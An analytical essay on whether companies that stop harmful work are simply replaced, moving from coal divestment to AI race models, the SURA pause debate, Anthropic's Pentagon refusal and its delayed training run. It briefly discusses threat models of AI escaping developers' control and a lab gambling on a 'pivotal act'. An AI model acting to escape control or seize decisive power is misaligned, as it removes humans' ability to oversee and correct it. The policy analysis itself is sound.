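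Bellon's findings give a reason to expect worse conduct eventually. For decades, people in the Niger Delta have blamed Shell's pipelines for ruining their land and water, and some have taken the company to court in London and The Hague. They will find it harder to do that to an owner with no parent company in Europe. But Shell's record in the delta was poor enough that a new owner would not find it hard to match. Less than two years after the sale, it is too early to tell from flaring or spills whether conduct will get worse. It will be difficult to tell even later, because theft and sabotage cause many of the spills, and they rise and fall for reasons unrelated to who owns the pipeline.

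### Closing instead of selling

When a company sells a mine or an oil field, the buyer has paid for it and means to use it, so the replacement share for that asset is about 1. Studies of sales can therefore help show whether new owners behave worse, but they can't show how much of the output others would replace if the owner closed the asset.

Companies and their critics both blur the difference between stopping and selling. Glencore, a mining and trading company based in Switzerland, has argued that selling its coal mines would not reduce emissions, and that it would do better to keep them and gradually wind them down. The first claim is right, and the 888 factory sales support it. But it doesn't justify keeping the mines open for as long as Glencore plans to, because the company could close them sooner without selling them. In 2024 Glencore also bought most of a large Canadian business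 that mines coal for steelmaking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is responsibly winding down coal mining.

In 2021 Anglo American moved its South African mines that produced coal for power stations into a new company, Thungela, and gave shares in it to Anglo's own shareholders. Anglo's emissions figures improved. Thungela, whose only business was coal, later bought a coal mine in Australia.

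Investors who sell their shares in a coal company have the same problem on a smaller scale, since somebody has to buy them. Selling may also reduce supervision of the company. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs* (2025), when big funds such as CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, sold out of coal, the mining companies lost owners who had been monitoring them. Consistent with this, Shive and Forster found that listed firms emitted less when mutual funds owned more of their shares. This is a fair argument for remaining a shareholder, provided the shareholder actually presses the company to change.

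A bank that refuses a new loan is more like a business that closes than one that sells, because the borrower has to find another lender itself. This may be why Green and Vallee found that plants shut down, while Duchin and colleagues found that they kept running under new owners. Gözlügöl warns that some banks leave by selling their existing loans to private credit funds, and in those cases the borrower notices no change.

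Few companies have shut profitable mines or oil fields while demand was strong, so there is little good evidence on closure. Most coal mines close because they are losing money or have run out of coal, and would soon have stopped anyway. Mount Arthur, a very large coal mine that BHP owns in New South Wales, is about the closest the industry has come to closing a mine early while demand was strong. BHP tried to sell it but received no offer it was willing to accept. In 2022 it decided to keep mining until 2030 and then close, years before the coal would run out. Even there, the high cost of restoring the land had put buyers off, so BHP was not giving up a large sale price. A company that closes a mine receives no sale price and pays for the clean-up itself, which is a good reason to take its motives more seriously than those of a company that sells.

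## Models and arguments about one AI company stopping alone

The break-even formula for coal and oil fits AI poorly. Coal's harm is roughly proportional to the amount burned, so if other producers replace half the output a company gives up, about half the harm returns. The people who worry most about AI expect something more like a single catastrophe, in which a system escapes its developers' control or gives someone overwhelming power. The risk then depends on who builds the first such system, when they build it, and how much pressure they face from rivals.

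A different formula suits this case better. Suppose that a careful company, if it stays in the race, has a probability q of leading when dangerous systems arrive. Let c be the risk of catastrophe if it leads, and l the risk if another company leads. Let a be the risk that the careful company adds by taking part, because more competition makes everyone hurry. Then:

risk if it stays = qc + (1 − q)l + a

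risk if it leaves = l

Staying makes the world safer only if a is less than q(l − c).

Suppose q is 30%, c is 10% and l is 20%. If racing adds no risk, the risk is 17% when the company stays and 20% when it leaves. If the company's presence adds four percentage points, the risk when it stays is 21%, so leaving would be safer. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

The ten-point gap in conduct contributes only three points here, because the company leads only 30% of the time. A company that is unlikely to lead can offset very little of the harm from racing, so the replacement claim is a poor reason to found another laboratory that will probably trail.

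The value of c also has to include the risk from other developers after the careful company has won. Suppose the company's own system carries a 10% risk, and a rival's system a few months later carries a further 12%. The combined risk is about 21%, which is worse than if the company had never taken part. Leading therefore helps only if the leader can reduce the risk from the companies behind it.

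The formula also treats l as fixed, although a company's departure might change it. If the departure delayed dangerous systems, and people used the extra time to lower l from 20% to 16%, leaving would be better than staying even if racing did no harm.

### Race models

Much of the formal work on the harm from racing starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI turns out well. If the AI turns out badly, every team gets nothing; otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures how much teams mind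 losing to each other.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. The runner-up holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing half as much, the chance would be 40%.

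The table shows the chance of disaster at full enmity when capability varies over twice as wide a range as safety.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's lead is likely to be smaller. But if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, an extra team can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is more likely to have capability to spare.

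More surprisingly, a team that knows it is in a close race has a reason to cut corners that a team without this information lacks. AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so their situation is closest to the last column. The model concerns knowledge of capability, so it is not an argument against all openness. Companies that want to stop together, for example, need to know whether their rivals have stopped.

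In the model, when every company's capability is public, the danger depends only on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's advantage doubles on average and the danger falls. If a company further back leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves a race of three or more, the runner-up takes its place, with an advantage over the next company that is on average as large as the old leader's was. The weak form of the replacement claim therefore holds, on average, for every company except the runner-up.

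The model can't produce the strong form of the replacement claim, because all its teams have the same values and would behave the same way in the same position. It also doesn't include time, so delay has no value in it, and its teams can't make agreements.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the start of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if the other did, and races only because it fears that the other won't. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. They reason that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring decisive military power, racing towards it risks war and loss of control, which neither government wants. If they are right, a government that proves it has stopped removes its rival's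 main reason to race. But this depends on both governments understanding the danger, since one that doubted it might take the lead when the other stopped.

### "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander posted an essay, "Against SURA", on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA believe that companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing. Alexander adds that these supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

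Alexander wants AI development to pause, but only if everyone pauses. In an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of an opponent who keeps mistaking a proposal for a joint pause with China for a proposal that America pause alone. He calls working for a global pause Plan A, and everything else Plan C.

Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so a large share of the good outcomes depends on Plan C. Under Plan C, it matters whether the leading companies employ people who care about alignment. If those people all resign and the careful companies all stop, somebody else will lead. In the formula, SURA sets q to zero before anyone knows whether Plan A has worked.

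Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. Precautions cost money and time, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and companies would then take more risks. This is close to the result Δ/e in the race model. Decker also thinks a pause now would come too early, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that now looks harmless. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

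Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, starts from the opposite presumption, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results), but that racing to superintelligence does seem wrong by a deontologist's standards. That judgement rests more on complicity than on consequences.

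His practical disagreement with Alexander is narrower. He agrees that the world may have to rely on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's best point. He also agrees that it would damage Plan C if everyone followed SURA to the letter. But since nobody is deciding for everyone, he considers the effect of a little more advocacy of this kind. He admits that this effect is unclear, but he expects reasonable forms of such advocacy to help both Plan C and Plan A, while Alexander thinks SURA hurts both.

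Mowshowitz is right to separate the two questions. The first few safety researchers to leave a company might do more good by speaking publicly than they did inside it, while losing the last few could be disastrous. Alexander's argument is about the whole group leaving, so it gives little guidance to one employee considering leaving now.

### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises a proposal in Plan C for how careful companies could use their position. Under this proposal, the careful companies race to get as far ahead of the others as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up.

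*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic is already following a version of this plan. In CA23's account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. After that, it will let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", one decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. A pivotal act would deal with the rivals who arrive later, but it is an alarming thing for a private company to attempt. CA23 accepts that the strategy is one of very few that anyone has worked out in full, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

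One factual disagreement is over how big the lead would be. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use.

The size of the lead depends on which companies count as careful. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do, and they can agree to pause together, they have their 6–12 month lead over China. If only Anthropic does, it has only until OpenAI and Google catch up. So anyone who defends Anthropic by calling its competitors reckless is also saying that it will have very little time.

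How much time safety work needs is even less certain. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that. If alignment is equally likely to require any amount of extra time from zero to five years, a three-month lead has a 5% chance of being enough and a twelve-month lead has a 20% chance. AI systems that do the research themselves could improve those odds considerably, because they might do years of human work in a few months, but the company would have to trust the systems it was trying to make safe.

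The plan also requires the leader to stop when its product is most valuable. That may be very difficult for a company that has spent years telling its investors and staff that it must stay ahead.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea and had admitted this deep in the essay. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one frontier company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The company would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

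This changes the calculation a great deal. With the earlier numbers, staying in the race means a 17% risk. Suppose a joint pause would lower the risk to 5%. If a company leaves for good and nobody follows, the risk is 20%, so leaving needs a 20% chance of bringing about a joint pause to break even. But if the company can come back after a few months, it still has some chance of leading. Suppose that chance, q, has fallen from 30% to 25%. The risk if nobody joins is then 17.5%, and the pause breaks even with a 4% chance that the others join.

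The argument therefore depends on how little ground the company loses while it waits. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that people who can no longer work on frontier models may leave and speed up a rival's work, or stay and break the pause. It suggests plenty of early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave. Irving's plan to move staff to products serves the same purpose and also keeps money coming in.

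The company can also define the pause for itself, which Irving counts as an advantage. It knows its own teams and can stop some work without disrupting the rest, and it could tighten the definition later with other companies and governments. But it could also choose a definition that requires it to give up very little.

Simulations by Lifland's group show how much the definition of a pause matters. They estimate that delaying one run of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic has done, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would do more, if the developer kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress. It would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks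 and automation of nearly all office work by about four. With a wait of 60–90 days, those delays grow to about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively. These are all medians from very wide ranges, but a pause that covers capability research is clearly a much bigger step than one that covers a single training run.

Irving and Alexander also disagree about which promise companies would find easier to make. Promising to pause if others pause seems easier than pausing first. Irving answers that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do. That seems right, but his own plan has a similar difficulty, because the company that pauses first has to decide whether its rivals have followed while it loses ground to them. For example, it might be unclear whether OpenAI had followed if it delayed one model but continued its research.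 Announcing a deadline and a test in advance would make the decision harder to manipulate.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from GovAI, avoids some of this by starting from a test result, which the first company to pause can show the others. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They study the danger, add precautions and resume only when they meet safety conditions. But the scheme needs the other companies to cooperate, while Irving's plan is for a company whose rivals have not agreed to anything.

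Another factual disagreement is over how likely others are to follow. Many lenders stopped financing coal without a binding agreement, but coal was in decline, whereas AI companies would be holding back during a boom. A trial pause would produce better evidence than any model can, because people could observe how competitors responded.

### Every side thinks it is the careful one

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan to build a lead because anyone can adopt it. In the 2010s, Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, unlike violence, which works equally well for both. Buterin admired that idea and thinks Plan C is its opposite. He finds the plan much the same in practice as the openly domineering case for winning the AI race, because in each, people who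 are sure they are the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side can.

Suppose that three companies each estimate their own risk at 10% and their rivals' at 20%, when all three would in fact carry a 20% risk. Using the formula, each concludes that it should stay. Each is wrong, because its presence does not reduce the risk and adds to the pressure on the others. The companies can make this mistake honestly, by underestimating their own risk.

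Buterin's objection means that a company's own confidence is very poor evidence that it is safer than the others, because careless companies would be confident too. The three companies could still differ in how dangerous they are, and one might really carry a 10% risk.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander supports bargains from which both sides gain. He wants a pause by everyone first, and failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they might not manage one. If bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

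In one of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than the competition, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

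The two sets of analogies differ mainly in their values for a and c. A soldier who stays in the Ukrainian army does little to endanger the whole world, so a is small, and a Ukrainian victory is far better than a Russian one. In Pace's examples, the better group's project is nearly as dangerous as the worse group's and adds a second danger to the first. We can't determine the right values for AI from either set.

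The comparison with nuclear disarmament also exaggerates what a company would give up. Under Irving's proposal, the company keeps its existing models, customers and researchers and stops only developing more powerful models, which an arms control negotiator would call a freeze rather than disarmament.

### How hard alignment is, and what changes politics

Alexander recognises that SURA makes more sense to someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, at least in a race. The formula supports this. If the risk is 85% under a careful company and 90% under a careless one, and q is still 30%, staying is worth only 1.5 points. If a joint stop would cut the risk to 5%, leaving for good is better than staying even if it has only a 2% chance of bringing one about. Staying isn't worth much either if alignment is so easy that even careless companies will probably manage it. The replacement claim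 is strongest between these extremes, where care makes a large difference and a few months of extra work might be enough.

Mowshowitz is unsure where on this scale the truth lies. He respects those who think alignment under Plan C is almost certain to fail, but he is not fully convinced. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause until then would never end. His objection is fair for pauses that wait for certainty, but Irving's pause would end much sooner if the others didn't follow.

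Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, people who reject slowing down are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He wants the world at least to develop the ability to stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger. But he also worries that unwise restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage, and that a joint stop might not last. Research on better algorithms is harder to monitor than access to large numbers of chips, and as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more dangerous. An estimate of 5% risk under a joint pause may therefore be too low.

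The remaining factual dispute is about who can persuade governments to act. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit the major companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. CA23 counts commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy, which favours staying. Decker warns that if critics treat working for an AI company as indecent, the companies will see every warning as an enemy's ploy and stop listening. Both routes could work on different people. A warning from someone who has given up a large salary is hard to dismiss as marketing. A company that is still building can tell politicians what its newest models do and offer to stop in exchange for a law that stops its rivals.

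## What happened when AI companies held back

AI companies have occasionally turned down a contract, kept a model off the market or delayed a training run. What their rivals did next is the most direct evidence on the replacement claim for AI, but there are only a few cases, and each is complicated.

The cases also differ in what the company gave up. When a company gives up a contract, the customer needs another supplier, and a rival can offer a model it has already built. When a company withholds a product, users need a substitute. When it stops its most advanced research, others fill the gap only if they advance further or faster than they otherwise would have. AI companies use the replacement claim mainly to defend their research, but the clearest examples of replacement involve contracts.

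### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme to have software pick out vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology as a subcontractor. About 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March.

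That gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers. Palantir, which analyses data for armed forces and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work, and the weapons start-up Anduril also joined. In 2021 Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, published procurement records showing that Microsoft and Amazon had received Maven subcontracts worth about $50 million. Google had told its staff that its deal was worth only $9 million.

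Maven has since become far bigger than the project Google left. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that its software has replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data-analysis systems. The Pentagon would probably have expanded Maven even if Google had stayed, so Google's leaving didn't cause the growth. But it clearly didn't stop the growth either, and the replacement share was probably close to 1.

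It is harder to say whether the replacers behaved worse. Google had worked on labelling objects in video, and Maven later helped officers choose targets, but the Pentagon might well have asked Google for the same thing if it had stayed. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). By then the Pentagon was looking for companies to replace Anthropic, so Google had become a possible replacer.

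### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the American government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic excluded its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

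Lawfare reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused on the 26th. Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

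President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said included the same two restrictions, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

Replacing Claude took months, although the new contracts were signed within hours. *A Tale of Three Contracts* notes that after OpenAI and xAI had signed, Claude was still the only model running on classified networks, because theirs weren't ready. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which set a deadline at the start of September. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology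 chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

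Replacing Claude at the Pentagon took about seven months, and Anthropic did its best to prevent a gap in the Pentagon's access. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the change took. If Anthropic had cut off access in February instead, the Pentagon would have had no replacement ready on its classified networks.

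Google, OpenAI and xAI also already had Pentagon AI contracts, which they had won in July 2025 alongside Anthropic (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute. OpenAI and xAI would therefore have got some of their current military work anyway, probably alongside Claude.

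Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He speaks for the side that removed Claude, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the lack of agents and other connections in the Pentagon's general AI portal, so this doesn't compare the models themselves.

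### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), and amended the surveillance terms on 2 March.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Wide use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with limits |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
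| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until AI is reliable enough and has proper oversight | AI may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |

The two companies ended up fairly close on surveillance. Amodei had objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that mass analysis of purchased data is mostly legal, so a contract that only required the Pentagon to obey the law would have allowed it. OpenAI's amendment addresses this directly, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument.

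The two companies differ more on weapons. Anthropic wanted a ban, while OpenAI's clause depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they change later. The published extract gives a date for one weapons directive, but no date for its general reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy".

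OpenAI relies more on technical protection. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters in place and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Restricting the model to the cloud is a serious obstacle for a drone out of radio contact, but a smaller one for a weapon with a reliable connection. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI was at least as careful as the company it replaced, but outsiders would need both full contracts to check.

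They would also need to know how the military uses the models. Biddle (2026) found from government records that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). That is evidence of what the military asked for, but OpenAI may not have agreed to it.

### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's rivals mostly took over work that Anthropic had been glad to do. It is not publicly known whether any of them now supplies the two uses it refused. The replacement share for the contract as a whole was near 1, but the share for the refused uses, which is the one that matters for judging the refusal, could be anything from 0 to 1.

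Anthropic's refusal may also have made OpenAI, which replaced it, more careful. The Decoder reports that users rallied to Anthropic and pushed its app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI published its contract details under pressure. Days later, OpenAI amended its contract to include stronger surveillance terms. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI attributes the amendment to its talks with the Pentagon, but the backlash probably contributed.

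Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on 13 October, and Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

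Anthropic could have used the replacement claim to justify signing. Rivals were willing to take the work, and a company inside the Pentagon's systems could have kept some influence over how the military used them. Instead, Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" accept, and that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. His reasoning is closer to that of Bernard Williams's George than to the argument in Anthropic's constitution. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training even if rivals didn't, because it expected careless rivals to set the pace. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that supplying AI for some uses is wrong even when someone else would do it, but that building frontier models is not. The refusal shows that Anthropic doesn't treat a rival's willingness to do something as sufficient reason to do it.

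Losing the Pentagon's business had no obvious effect on Anthropic's place at the frontier. It released its newest models in November 2026, and Karpf still described it as winning the AI race. OpenAI took over the Pentagon's business without having to invent a more powerful kind of model. The dispute changed who supplied the military, but it is very weak evidence about how far or how fast anyone's research would go if Anthropic stopped.

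### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. "Core Views on AI Safety" says the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei has also said he worried that a release would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and quickly attracted a very large number of users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

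Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back doesn't prove that restraint is futile, though people often cite it as proof because OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later and took the market. The Atlantic later reported that, before the launch, rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI and its leaders were anxious not to be beaten. If that is right, OpenAI was responding to a release it feared, not to Claude's absence, and Anthropic's restraint failed to calm the race partly because rivals couldn't see it. Had Anthropic announced that it was holding Claude back, OpenAI might have felt less hurry, though it might also have seen an opportunity.

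Holding back Claude may have delayed the chatbot boom by several months, but only if Claude would have started it, which is far from certain. Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and few people cared. Google had demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from general release, so more than one company was withholding a chatbot, and any of them could have released one first.

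Frontier research was on a different timetable from product releases. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one in ChatGPT, in August 2022, before either OpenAI or Anthropic had a chatbot on the market. Anthropic also kept doing research, so its decision to hold back was not a pause in development. The decision affected when the public got a product, and perhaps how much money went into AI and when.

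GPT-2 gives a better idea of how long it takes to copy a withheld model. Six months after OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy similar in size to the version OpenAI was withholding. But OpenAI had published its method, and the copy required only about $50,000 of computing, whereas few groups could afford to copy a frontier model in 2026.

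### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare treats the episode as part of a system that amounts to licensing AI models.

There is little public evidence of whether customers moved to OpenAI or Google, used one of Anthropic's older models, or waited, so this is a weak test of what customers do when a leading product disappears. If most stayed with the older models, those models largely replaced the missing one, and rivals gained very little.

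Usage records could settle this. Services such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to models from many developers, so they can see when customers switch from one day to the next. But these customers can change models unusually easily. A bank that had spent months building its software around Claude might well wait out a short interruption.

Even good records would need careful interpretation. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and if that overlapped with Anthropic's withdrawal, one of the most obvious substitutes was also hard to get. The government had also imposed Anthropic's withdrawal, so customers may have expected it to end or feared that a rival's models would be withdrawn too. They might react differently if Anthropic had removed the models by choice and said it might never bring them back. Also, 19 days is far too short for a competitor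 to train a frontier model in response.

There may be other cases that outsiders can't study. Amodei writes that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In February he said that one such decision, cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, had cost several hundred million dollars. That figure measures Anthropic's sacrifice, but measuring replacement would require knowing what those companies used instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act.

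### The delayed training run

The current delay is the only one of these cases that directly concerns frontier research. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. He says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

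*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the other steps in the essay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. It paused general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

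This is only a partial stop, because smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake delay would risk an employee exposing it. That risk makes a lie less likely, but an honest company could still announce a delay that sets it back less than it appears to.

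Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently, but this is not evidence that they are filling a gap left by the delay. They also released frequent updates before it, and as of 5 December they had known about it for less than a week, unless word had leaked. Any model they release this month was probably in training well before Amodei's announcement.

OpenAI's plans are especially hard to interpret because it had already paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict the company. If OpenAI speeds up this winter, it may be making up for time it lost during that pause.

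Customers have little reason to leave yet, because Anthropic's existing models are still on sale. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but a fall would have been better evidence that the market expected rivals to profit.

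A proper test would require knowing what the rivals had planned before they heard about the delay. An auditor could compare OpenAI's and Google's training schedules from mid-November with what the companies do by mid-2027. The most relevant changes would be a training run that starts early, uses more chips than planned or goes ahead with fewer safety checks. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators with the same access at its rivals could collect these records without publishing trade secrets.

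It would also help to know what Anthropic does with the computing power it had set aside. If it uses the chips for smaller experiments, it gives up less than the full six weeks of research. If it lets a cloud company rent them to a rival, the delay could help that rival train its own models.

Even with those records, there would be no good comparison group. Researchers studying CVS could compare states where it had many shops with states where it had none, but every AI developer heard Amodei's news at the same time. The closest substitute would be to compare Anthropic's nearest rivals, which presumably have the most to gain from its absence, with developers further behind. But the two groups differ in so many other ways that the results would be suggestive at best.

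The effect may also be too small to see. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Training runs and releases can easily slip by weeks for ordinary reasons, which would hide any response of that size.

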